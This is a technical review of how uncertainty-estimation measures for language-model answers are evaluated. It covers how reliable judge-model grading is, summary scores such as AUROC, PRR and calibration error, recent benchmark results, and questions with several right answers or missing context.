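Researchers rely heavily on automatic grading but rarely check it. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Only six used human grades, while 26 used a judge model and 19 used word overlap. Of the 61 papers that graded answers automatically, 14 compared the grades with human judgement.

They then graded 100 answers by hand for each combination of model and question set, covering trivia and ambiguous questions. They calculated the AUROC of seven measures using both the human grades and automatic ones, and classed each automatic grader as good, medium or bad by how closely its grades matched the human ones. The table shows the best and worst measures by human grades in three of the twelve settings. Semantic confidence is the share of sampled answers that don't contradict the answer being graded, and entropy is calculated over the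 samples without grouping them by meaning.

| Setting | Measure | Human grades | Good graders | Medium graders | Bad graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Llama 8B | Verbalized confidence (best) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| | Semantic confidence (worst) | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Trivia, Qwen 7B | Semantic confidence (best) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| | Entropy (worst) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
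| Ambiguous questions, Llama 8B | P(True) (best) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| | Entropy (worst) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The best measures generally lost the most. Random errors would cause some of this loss, because they lower high AUROCs more than low ones. Selection probably explains another part, since the best of seven measures on 100 answers was likely somewhat lucky. But neither explains why the score for the entropy of Qwen's answers rose from 0.67 to 0.96 with bad graders. P(True) fell from first place to below chance on ambiguous questions, which is another reason to be cautious about its very low score on ALCUNA.

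An automatic grader's agreement with human grades only roughly predicted whether it ranked the uncertainty measures correctly. Graders that agreed well with people could still produce different rankings, because the ranking also depends on whether a grader's mistakes fall on confident or uncertain answers. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend comparing the grader's ranking of the measures directly with the ranking from a sample of human grades.

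Their results also weaken the case for preferring judge models. For Llama 8B on trivia, ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.1 was one of the three best automatic graders, with two judge models, but raising the cut-off to 0.3 put it in the medium group. The low cut-off probably helps because it accepts correct full-sentence answers when the reference answer is very short, as in the Helsinki example.

A judge can also be more accurate for one model's answers than for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but with Mistral Large as the judge it appeared 12.7 points lower. The judge's acceptance rate was 38 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones when judging Qwen, but only 9 points higher when judging Gemma.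 Correcting both models' results with the same set of error rates made Gemma appear even worse, at 33 points below Qwen.

Fiedler studied accuracy rather than uncertainty, but the same problem affects evaluations of uncertainty measures. Comparing several measures on one model's answers at least subjects them all to the same grading errors. However, a measure could appear to work better on Qwen than on Gemma only because the judge grades Qwen's answers more accurately.

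### What each score rewards

Even with perfect grades, the ranking can depend on the score that summarizes the results:

| Score | What it rewards | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Right answers having lower uncertainty than wrong ones | Requires a cut-off for graded quality |
| PRR | High quality among the answers kept | Depends on the rejection limit |
| Area under the accuracy-rejection curve | High accuracy among the answers kept | Also rewards a more accurate model |
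| Calibration error (lower is better) | Confidence values that match accuracy | Requires scores that work as probabilities |
| Rank-calibration error (lower is better) | Average quality that falls steadily as uncertainty rises | Ignores how much quality falls |

An accuracy-rejection curve shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as a program rejects more of the uncertain ones. The area under the curve is useful for comparing whole systems, but it can mislead about the quality of an uncertainty measure because it also depends on the model's accuracy. Random uncertainty scores give an area of 0.80 for a model that answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, while even a perfect measure reaches only 0.77 for a model that answers 40 per cent correctly. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) corrects for differences in accuracy.

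To compute the expected calibration error, a program sorts *N* answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy:

ECE = (*n*₁/*N*) |accuracy₁ − confidence₁| + … + (*n*_B/*N*) |accuracy_B − confidence_B|

Suppose ten answers have a confidence of 0.9 and six are right, while ten others have a confidence of 0.5 and five are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0, so ECE, their average, is 0.15. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, treats ECE as secondary to scores that measure ranking. In one experiment in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, semantic entropy had a slightly higher AUROC than semantic density, a related measure (0.77 against 0.76), but a clearly worse calibration error (0.45 against 0.37).

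Rank-calibration error applies the idea of calibration to scores in any unit. For an answer with uncertainty *U*, let *q*(*U*) be the average quality of answers with that uncertainty, and let *U*′ be the uncertainty of another randomly chosen answer:

RCE = average of | P(*U*′ ≤ *U*) − P(*q*(*U*′) ≥ *q*(*U*)) |

The first probability is the answer's rank by uncertainty, and the second is its rank by expected quality. Suppose four equal groups of answers, from least to most uncertain, have accuracies of 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. The two ranks differ by one place out of four for each of the middle groups and match for the other two, so the error is (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.125.

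Rank-calibration error depends only on the order of the groups' accuracies. If the accuracies are 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, from the least to the most uncertain group, the error is a perfect 0, although the AUROC is about 0.51 and the uncertainty measure is almost useless. Accuracies of 0.95, 0.97, 0.05 and 0.03 give a worse error of 0.125, although the AUROC is 0.96. Rank-calibration error can show where a measure puts groups in the wrong order, but it can't show how well the measure detects wrong answers.

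### Rejection limits in PRR

PRR values are comparable only between papers that use the same rejection limit, and recent studies use different limits. Agnimo and colleagues calculate it up to 100 per cent rejection. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) stops at 75 per cent because nobody would reject every answer in practice. *ReDAct* (2026), which studies when a small model should hand a decision to a larger one, stops at 50 per cent so that extreme rejection can't inflate the results.

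These limits can change which measure ranks higher. Suppose two measures each sort a large set of answers into quarters, from most to least certain, with the order random within each quarter. Half of all the answers are right.

| | Accuracy by quarter | PRR up to 50% | PRR up to 75% | PRR up to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 1.0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Measure B | 0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.0 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

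Measure A is good at finding answers that are certainly right, and measure B is good at finding answers that are certainly wrong. B performs clearly better with a limit of 50 per cent, but A performs better with either of the higher limits.

The quality metric used to compute PRR can also vary within one paper. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) uses accuracy for multiple-choice and math questions, a learned translation metric called COMET for translations, and AlignScore for the rest. Each metric suits its task, but an average across tasks combines different kinds of quality.

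### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Decide what the measure should detect. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* distinguishes wrong answers from answers that a supplied document doesn't support and from questions that are ambiguous or have no answer. Each target needs its own labels.
2. Generate one set of answers per model and apply every measure to it. Fix the quality metric, its cut-off or prompt, and the rejection limit before looking at any results.
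3. Use exact checks where the task allows them, such as option letters, numerical results or program tests.
4. For free text, have at least two people grade a random sample from each model and dataset. About 100 answers can expose a poor grader, but they can't separate similar measures. If half of them are right, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of about 0.10 in either direction.
5. Grade all the answers with several judges from different model families, preferably excluding the family of the model that wrote them. Calculate the scores for each judge separately, then average them.
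6. On the human-graded sample, check whether the judges rank the measures in the same order as people do. Good agreement on individual grades is not enough.
7. Include answer length and random scores as baselines. If length does much better with automatic grades than with human ones, suspect a shared bias and compare the measures among answers of similar length.
8. Report AUROC and PRR for each model and dataset, with margins of error from resampling the questions. Add calibration error only for scores meant as probabilities.
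9. If reasonable judges disagree about which of two measures is better, treat the comparison as undecided.

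## Larger benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

The comparison on ALCUNA used one model and one set of unfamiliar questions. Three larger benchmarks are broader. In May 2026, Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 measures on four tasks and three models. They took many of the precautions just listed, including human labels for one task, a second judge for the others, answer length as a baseline, and margins of error. *The Origins of Stochasticity*, from June 2026, tested 21 measures on newer models, with and without written reasoning. The LM-Polygraph benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025, has the most useful evidence on short and long outputs.

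### Forty-six measures on four tasks

Agnimo and colleagues classify errors by the evidence that should support an answer. An intrinsic hallucination lacks support in the text supplied with the question. An extrinsic hallucination lacks support in what the model should know from its training. They used one task of the intrinsic kind and three of the extrinsic kind:

- RAGTruth tests answers about a supplied text. Models summarized articles, answered questions about passages and put data into words. People marked every stretch that the source contradicted or did not support, and a single mark makes the answer an error.
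- PreciseWikiQA has short questions about Wikipedia articles, which the model answers from memory. A judge model grades the answers, and the researchers leave out those in which the model declined.
- LongWiki asks for long answers from memory. The judge checks each claim against Wikipedia, and the grade rewards both accuracy and the number of supported claims.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about invented entities. The right response is to reject the false premise, and going along with it is an error.

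The models were Mistral 7B and the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, all from 2023. The researchers chose them because of RAGTruth, whose human labels apply only to the answers that six models wrote for the dataset. Newly generated answers would have no labels. Many measures also need a model's internal values, so the researchers kept the three small open models of those six and used them for the other tasks too. For RAGTruth, they ran the existing answers back through the models to recover the token probabilities.

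The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models.

| Measure | Supplied text | Short facts | Long answers | Nonexistent entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Degree score (entailment) | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Degree score (no contradiction) | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
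| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Attention score | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Two of these measures are new here. Claim-conditioned probability takes the ten most likely tokens at each position. An NLI model sorts them into those that agree with the chosen token, those that contradict it and the rest, which the measure ignores. The measure then computes the share of the remaining probability that lies on the tokens that agree, and multiplies these shares over the whole answer. The attention score is a sum over every token in the prompt and the answer, so it tends to grow with length. A token adds more to the score when it gives little attention weight to itself.

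Claim-conditioned probability is the only measure in the table that scores above 0.6 on all four tasks, and its best score is a moderate 0.73.

### How far a ranking carries over

The researchers ranked the measures separately for each combination of dataset and model, then compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. For a fixed model, the average correlation between datasets was only 0.09 to 0.13. This means that two measures kept the same order from one dataset to another about 55 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

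Rankings carried over better between models on the same dataset. The correlation was 0.71 for long answers, 0.66 for short facts, 0.34 for supplied text and 0.30 for nonexistent entities, which means that between 65 and 86 per cent of pairs kept the same order.

The contrast probably overstates how much more the dataset matters than the model. All three models are small and of similar age, and two belong to the same family, while the tasks differ even in what counts as an error. Many users would find the correlation between two sets of short factual questions more useful, but this design does not provide it. Chance also lowers some of the correlations. Llama 7B rejected only 72 of the 2,000 false premises, so many of its AUROCs on that task have a standard deviation of about 0.04, which is larger than the gaps between many of the measures.

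The choice of summary score mattered much less. Within each combination of dataset and model, AUROC and PRR ranked the measures almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.98. Replacing the Llama judge with a Qwen judge also changed the rankings little, with correlations of at least 0.90. This held even for Mistral's long answers, where the two judges agreed on whether an answer was right for only 72 per cent of them. However, both judges are large models, and nobody checked this Qwen judge against human grades, so the result does not rule out shared errors.

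The definition of an error can greatly change how uncertainty measures rank, even on the same set of answers. RAGTruth distinguishes statements that contradict the source from statements that the source does not support. When an answer counted as an error if it contained any such statement, the two kinds of error gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.93. When each answer was instead graded by the share of its tokens that people had marked, the correlations between the PRR rankings became negative, from −0.12 to −0.56. Measures that ranked high for detecting contradictions then tended to rank low for detecting unsupported statements.

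### Short facts and nonexistent entities

The appendix gives results for each model. These are the AUROCs on short facts, followed by those on nonexistent entities:

| Measure | Facts, Mistral 7B | Facts, Llama 7B | Facts, Llama 13B | Nonexistent, Mistral 7B | Nonexistent, Llama 7B | Nonexistent, Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
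| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Degree score (entailment) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| P(True) | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Robust density estimation | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Number of tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

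These models answered only 7 to 14 per cent of the short questions correctly. The probability of a single answer was still useful, and it predicted errors better than semantic entropy in all three models. This agrees with Aichberger and colleagues' argument for scoring one answer. The degree score was clearly better still for Mistral and Llama 13B. P(True) and the distances were mostly close to chance.

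The results on nonexistent entities are harder to interpret. Llama 7B accepted 96 per cent of the false premises, Mistral 94 and Llama 13B 83. For Llama 13B, maximum sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.76 and perplexity 0.25, although both use the same token probabilities and differ only in that perplexity divides by length. Refusals were shorter than invented descriptions, so token count alone reached 0.87. Per token, Llama 13B was less certain when it refused than when it invented a description, so perplexity tended to rank the two in the wrong order, and the 0.76 came from the length of the answers.

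The same grading problem arose with ALCUNA, where a measure scored worse for assigning high uncertainty to "I don't know". It may also affect the degree score. If a model refuses in half of its samples and invents an answer in the other half, the samples disagree whichever kind of response the researchers grade.

As on ALCUNA, it is also unclear whether a refusal counts as true for P(True). The prompt contained none of the worked examples that had improved P(True)'s calibration in 2022. The figures of 0.26 and 0.39 for the 7B models are therefore weak evidence about whether those models can recognize an invented entity.

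The 2025 comparison, which used a Llama 7B model, described P(True) and density-based measures as superior on unfamiliar questions. But in the tests on nonexistent entities with the same model, P(True) and the Mahalanobis distance scored far below maximum sequence probability and semantic entropy.

### Why distances fall below chance

The Mahalanobis distance and the relative distance were each among the five weakest measures in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, and robust density estimation was among them in 7. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that these measures capture how typical an answer is, but a false answer is still an ordinary output of the model and may not lie far from the others. They add that the reference data, the layer and other settings could affect the results.

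Their explanation fits the short facts, where a wrong date looks much like a right one and the distances have an average AUROC of about 0.5. But it does not explain an AUROC of 0.27 on supplied text, which means the flawed answers were usually closer to the reference set than the good ones. Reversing the Mahalanobis distance there would give 0.76 for Mistral, 0.67 for Llama 7B and 0.77 for Llama 13B, compared with 0.76, 0.65 and 0.69 for the best measures used as intended.

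The reference set may explain this. The researchers fitted the distances to each task's training split, apparently without selecting correct answers. If that split resembles the test questions, most of the reference answers contain errors, and a small distance means that an answer is similar to flawed ones. If right answers also differ in form from wrong ones, the right answers become the outliers. For instance, a refusal looks unlike an invented description, and Llama 7B refused in only 4 per cent of cases. Vazhentsev and colleagues had already found that distances worked better when the reference set contained only good answers.

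This account is incomplete, because the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.60 for Llama 13B even though that model also refused in a minority of cases (17 per cent). Reversing the score in general would also be unsafe, since it would help on supplied text but not on short facts.

The benchmark also included a hybrid that averages an answer's percentile ranks by perplexity and by distance. Its AUROC was within 0.01 of perplexity's for every combination of dataset and model. An equal mixture should have differed more, especially where perplexity's AUROC was 0.25 and the distance's was 0.60. The software probably gave the distance very little weight, so these results are not a good test of combining the two families.

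### Answer length as a competitor

When models answered from supplied text, longer answers contained more errors. For Llama 13B, the share of answers in which people marked at least one error rose from 27 per cent in the shortest fifth to 85 per cent in the longest. Longer answers have more places for an unsupported statement, and length bias in an automatic grader cannot explain the rise because people marked the errors.

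For this model, the number of tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the uncertainty measures. To see what the measures added beyond length, the researchers compared answers of similar length. Maximum sequence probability had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.75 in all five length groups for Mistral, but was near or below chance for both Llama models. Length therefore largely explains its overall AUROC of 0.63 for Llama 13B, but not its 0.76 for Mistral.

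### Newer models and written reasoning

*The Origins of Stochasticity* tested five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families on trivia (TriviaQA), school math (GSM8K) and Python programming (HumanEval). It used seven metrics to assess ranking, calibration and coverage (how often a set of candidate answers contains a right one). The degree and eigenvalue scores performed best overall across models, tasks and metrics.

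A method that leads overall can still be weak on one task. *Functional Entropy* found that NLI models often treat different programs as equivalent, which would make any measure that relies on these models unreliable for code. The degree and eigenvalue scores can use word overlap instead of an NLI model, but two programs can do the same thing with few words in common.

The study tested models that gave only an answer and models that reasoned in writing first, and found that how well the measures worked depended on this setting as well as on the task. To see one way this can happen, suppose a model answers a problem with 42 in 60 per cent of attempts and 36 in the other 40 per cent, with or without written reasoning. Without reasoning, the model assigns these probabilities to the two answers. With reasoning, the written steps have already determined the result, so the model may give the final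 number a probability of 0.99, whether it is 42 or 36.

| | Answer only | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood of "42" | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Negative log-likelihood of "36" | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Degree score, ten samples split 6 and 4 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The probability of the final number no longer reflects any uncertainty, although the model is just as likely to be wrong. Scoring the entire text would include the uncertain steps, but also hundreds of tokens where the wording can vary harmlessly. The degree score still detects disagreement between samples, because each one follows its own line of reasoning to the end.

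Sychev and colleagues had suggested that entropy might predict errors better after some reasoning steps. That could be true if the entropy covers the steps themselves, but in this example entropy measured only at the answer would fail. Comparing final answers would also miss some inconsistencies, because different lines of reasoning can reach the same conclusion through inconsistent steps, as *The Origins of Stochasticity* points out.

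### Lower scores from larger models

The same study found that, among the models whose internal values were available, larger ones had lower uncertainty scores on every measure. The researchers suggest this may be an empirical scaling law, but five models in three families provide few sizes from which to infer one. Lower scores alone also would not show that larger models are better calibrated.

Suppose a small model has an average confidence of 0.60 and answers 50 per cent of questions correctly, while a large model has an average confidence of 0.95 and answers 70 per cent correctly. The large model is more accurate and has lower average uncertainty (0.05 rather than 0.40), but it is also more overconfident, because its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.25 rather than 0.10.

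Lower uncertainty scores do not imply better ranking either, since halving every score leaves AUROC and PRR unchanged. But a program with a fixed threshold would reject fewer answers after a switch to the larger model, and might accept wrong answers it used to reject. Anyone who changes models should therefore reset the threshold using graded answers.

### Short and long outputs

Vashurin and colleagues tested uncertainty measures on eleven datasets for tasks including question answering, translation and summarization. Maximum sequence probability did much worse on long outputs than on short ones, and they prefer sampling methods for the long ones.

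In a long text, a mistake can have little effect on the total negative log-likelihood. Suppose a 200-token biography averages 0.2 nats per token, or 40 nats in total. A wrong birth year to which the model gave a probability of 0.05 adds 3 nats. Fifteen more ordinary tokens would add as much, so a higher total could mean either an error or a slightly longer text.

Vashurin and colleagues therefore also score individual claims, using only the tokens that express each one. In the example, an ordinary claim of eight tokens scores 1.6 nats, and a claim of the same length with the wrong year scores 4.4. Maximum sequence probability, perplexity and token entropy are easy to adapt to individual claims. Sampling measures are harder to adapt, so Farquhar and colleagues asked new questions about each claim in their biographies. Claim scores can still miss errors, because a mistake early in a text can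 lead the model into further mistakes that may look probable in context.

The LongWiki results also suggest that samples help with long answers if they are compared for contradiction rather than entailment. The degree score based on entailment had an average AUROC of 0.75 on short facts and 0.57 on long answers, while the version based on the absence of contradiction had 0.69 and 0.65. The ranking of the two versions reversed between the tasks in all three models. This makes sense because two accurate biographies rarely entail each other if they include different details, but if they contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

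The LongWiki grade combines the share of an answer's claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, up to a target of 32. The AUROC calculation counts any grade below 0.5 as an error, including that of an answer with ten supported claims and no unsupported ones, which scores 0.476. Llama 13B wrote only 19 claims per answer on average, and at least 467 of its 1,999 answers counted as errors although half or more of their claims were supported. Ranking the measures by accuracy alone or by the number of supported claims gave similar orders, so the choice of grade probably affected the AUROC values more than the comparison between measures.

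### Where the benchmarks agree and why they differ

Agreement between the studies is best supported for short factual questions. The degree score did well on them in 2023 models, and it was one of the two best measures overall in a study of newer models that included trivia. Maximum sequence probability is a reasonable alternative when sampling takes too much compute, consistent with its strong results on very short outputs in the study by Vashurin and colleagues.

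The clearest conflict is between the broad lead of the degree and eigenvalue scores in *The Origins of Stochasticity* and their poor results on supplied text and nonexistent entities. The tasks are a more likely cause than the metrics, since AUROC and PRR agreed closely in the work of Agnimo and colleagues. The trivia, school math and programming tasks in *The Origins of Stochasticity* have right or wrong answers, and none of them gives credit for a refusal or penalizes a true statement because a document doesn't support it.

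Supplying the model with a text may in itself cause difficulty for the graph measures. In the first LM-Polygraph experiments, they also did worse than simpler entropies on CoQA, where the model reads a passage. However, those experiments graded answers by word overlap, which could have affected the ranking. On RAGTruth, the measures compare newly drawn samples, while the labels describe an older answer. Disagreement among the new samples may therefore be a poor indication of whether the older answer contains an unsupported sentence.

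The disagreement over density-based measures is partly about their purpose. Vashurin and colleagues describe them as good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, while Agnimo and colleagues tested whether they can rank answers within one dataset, where all the questions are of the same kind. The results of that test are a good reason not to use distances for ranking by default, but they do not show whether a distance could separate questions about invented entities from questions about real ones.

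The age and size of the models may matter most for P(True), which Agnimo and colleagues tested only on models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the sampling and probability measures, testing on the intended task is more urgent than testing on newer or larger models. For factual answers, Agnimo and colleagues recommend starting with graph measures based on contradiction when only text is available, and with maximum sequence probability or claim-conditioned probability when token probabilities are also available. They present these measures as candidates for users to validate on their own task.

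## Questions with several right answers or unclear wording

Most of the short questions in these benchmarks have one right answer, so a model whose answers vary is usually guessing. Users also ask questions that have several right answers, and questions that leave out something the model needs to know. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues tested how uncertainty measures behave in these two cases, which they call "output variability" and "input ambiguity". Researchers often label both as aleatoric, but only input ambiguity calls for a clarifying question, because when several answers are right the model can give any of them.

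### One question in three versions

The researchers started from 592 questions in *MAQA* (2024), a set by Yang, Yoo and Lee in which each question comes with a list of right answers. GPT-5 drafted three versions of each question:

- **One right answer.** The researchers picked an answer from the list at random, and GPT-5 added a clue that fits only that answer.
- **Several right answers.** GPT-5 changed the question to ask for any one item on the list. For example, a question about the two main factions in the English Civil War now asks for one of them.
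- **Missing context.** GPT-5 took the version with one right answer and removed a detail that the model needs. In an example from the instructions to GPT-5, a question about the first club to win the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup refers only to "those tournaments".

Graduate students then checked every draft. GPT-5 was worst at removing context. It often removed so much that only "Who said that?" was left, and the students edited 218 of these drafts and rejected 26. They kept the 539 questions that passed in all three versions, 1,617 in total. Because the three versions share a subject and the models' answers had similar lengths, neither subject nor length is likely to explain differences between the versions.

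Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 answered the questions, and GPT-5 graded the answers. When context was missing, a response counted as right only if it asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer. A person regraded a sample of the answers and agreed with GPT-5 on 98 to 100 per cent of them.

The researchers compared 16 uncertainty measures in four settings:

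| Setting | Number of questions | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 539 | Give wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones |
| Several right answers | 539 | The same, without penalizing a choice between right answers |
| One right answer, mixed with missing context | 1,078 | Also give high uncertainty to answers that lack the context |
| All three versions | 1,617 | All of the above |

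These are the PRRs of six measures, averaged over the five models:

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer and missing context | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Monte Carlo sequence entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
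| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Degree score (entailment) | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |

Semantic density is the share of the sampled answers' probability that lies close in meaning to the model's greedy answer.

All 16 measures had a higher average PRR on questions with one right answer than in the other three settings. Semantic density and verbalized confidence had the highest PRR on questions with one right answer, but theirs fell the most when several answers were right. In that setting, semantic entropy, Monte Carlo sequence entropy and sequence probability had almost the same PRR, and they remained close when the researchers combined all three versions.

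### Several right answers raise the uncertainty

Suppose a question has *N* right answers, and a model gives each a probability of 1/*N*. The negative log-likelihood of each answer is then ln *N*, or 1.39 nats for four answers. If a model instead gives a probability of 0.5 each to one right and one wrong answer to a different question, the negative log-likelihood of each is only 0.69 nats. The first model therefore appears less certain than the second, even though all of its answers are right and the second has a 50% chance of being wrong.

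Sampling several answers doesn't help, because the four answers differ in meaning and semantic entropy is also 1.39 nats. If eight samples contain each answer twice, the degree score is 1 − 16/64 = 0.75, compared with 0.46 in the Olympics example, where three of ten samples were wrong. Goloburda and colleagues cite a supporting finding from *MAQA* that the probability of the most likely answer falls as the number of right answers grows, but the total probability of the right answers stays about the same.

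Semantic entropy reaches its maximum of ln *N* only if the model gives all *N* answers equal probability. If it gives one of four answers a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the semantic entropy is 0.94 and the most likely answer has a negative log-likelihood of 0.36.

PRR falls because questions differ in how many right answers they have. A model that knows every right answer can have an entropy of up to 0.69 nats on a question with two right answers and up to 2.30 nats on a question with ten. Its right answers to the second question can then look more uncertain than wrong guesses on the first.

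### Missing context can leave the uncertainty low

When a question lacks context, a model may settle on one reading and answer it consistently. The following invented cases show why this is the opposite problem:

| Situation | Model's probabilities | Semantic entropy | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer, which the model knows | 0.95 for the right answer, 0.05 for a wrong one | 0.20 | Accept the answer |
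| One right answer, which the model doesn't know | 0.25 for each of four guesses | 1.39 | Reject the answer |
| Four right answers, all known | 0.25 for each | 1.39 | Accept the answer |
| Missing context | 0.95 for the answer to one reading, 0.05 for another | 0.20 | Ask the user |

No threshold on semantic entropy gives the best response in all four cases, because each entropy value occurs in one case where the program should accept the answer and in another where it should not.

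The models in the experiment almost never asked for the missing detail. Llama 8B asked for it in 3.5 per cent of the questions, Qwen in 0.7 per cent and the other three never did. The prompt probably contributed to these low rates, because it told the models to reply in one short sentence and provide only the answer. The rates therefore don't show how often they would ask in an ordinary conversation. The models' answers to the incomplete questions had lower uncertainty than wrong answers to complete questions.

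However, the measures did reflect some of the ambiguity. Of the 539 questions with one right answer, GPT-4.1 got 28 wrong, while all 539 of its answers to questions with missing context counted as wrong. Missing context accounted for 95 per cent of its errors in the mixed setting, so its PRR there depends mainly on how well a measure separates incomplete questions from complete ones. Sequence probability scored 0.42 and semantic entropy 0.39, both well above zero, so answers to incomplete questions tended to have higher uncertainty than right answers to complete ones.

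Verbalized confidence was the best measure in this setting for Llama 70B and Qwen, with a PRR of 0.53 for each. For GPT-4.1, it predicted errors very well on questions with one right answer (0.86) but poorly once incomplete questions were mixed in (0.31). Verbalized confidence may therefore be a good sign of whether a model can recall a fact, but not of whether a question is incomplete.

### The decline is larger in more accurate models

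The averages hide large differences between the models. This table gives each model's share of correct answers and the PRR of semantic entropy and sequence probability, with one right answer and then with several:

| Model | Correct | Semantic entropy | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69%, 76% | 0.611, 0.640 | 0.594, 0.585 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69%, 77% | 0.605, 0.484 | 0.564, 0.461 |
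| Qwen 2.5 14B | 65%, 71% | 0.533, 0.530 | 0.539, 0.550 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88%, 85% | 0.743, 0.237 | 0.707, 0.206 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95%, 92% | 0.454, 0.252 | 0.495, 0.284 |

Llama 70B and GPT-4.1 account for almost 90% of the average decline in both measures. Whether a question had several right answers made almost no difference for Llama 8B and Qwen. The log *N* argument may explain the contrast. A weaker model often has learned none of the right answers, so its answers vary mainly because it is guessing, and high uncertainty still predicts errors. A stronger model has learned more of them, so more of the variation is among right answers and doesn't indicate an error.

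The figures for the two strongest models also have weaknesses. GPT-4.1 made only 28 errors on one version and 44 on the other, so chance could account for part of its decline. Llama 70B made 62 and 83, and its decline of about 0.5 is too large to attribute to chance. Incomplete answer lists are another possible cause. Both strong models became slightly less accurate when several answers were acceptable, while the three weaker ones improved. If a strong model gives a right answer that is missing from the list, GPT-5 will probably mark that answer wrong, and such mistakes distort the results most for a model with few real errors. GPT-5 also had to reject any response containing an item not on the list, which penalizes models that name several answers.

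### Comparing the model's probabilities with the true ones

The experiments so far ask whether a measure can pick out wrong answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, ask whether it can show how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones. They assume that each question has a true distribution *p\** over its right answers, which records how likely each of them is. The model has its own distribution *p* over answers with different meanings. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

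total uncertainty = H(*p\**) + KL(*p\** ‖ *p*)

H(*p\**) is the entropy of the true distribution. It is the aleatoric part and doesn't depend on the model. The other part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions:

KL(*p\** ‖ *p*) = *p\**(*y*₁) ln( *p\**(*y*₁) / *p*(*y*₁) ) + … + *p\**(*y*_K) ln( *p\**(*y*_K) / *p*(*y*_K) )

Epistemic error is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Tomov and colleagues call it epistemic uncertainty, but "error" is clearer because nobody can compute it without knowing the true probabilities. It also differs from the mutual information in an ensemble, which measures disagreement between models.

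One of their questions asks for a component of the fire triangle, which consists of heat, fuel and oxygen. They estimate the true probabilities of these answers at 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The table compares two possible models, first with heat as the only right answer and then with all three as right answers.

| Model's probabilities for heat, fuel and oxygen | Entropy | Epistemic error if only heat is right | Epistemic error if all three are right |
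|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.36, 0.29 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

If "heat" is the only right answer, the model with higher entropy has the larger error, as users of entropy assume, but if all three answers are right, that model has the smaller error.

Tomov and colleagues prove that entropy must be informative about epistemic error when each question has one right answer. In that case, the epistemic error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. For example, if there are four possible answers and the entropy is at least 1.11 nats, no answer can have a probability above 0.6, so the error is at least −ln 0.6 = 0.51 nats.

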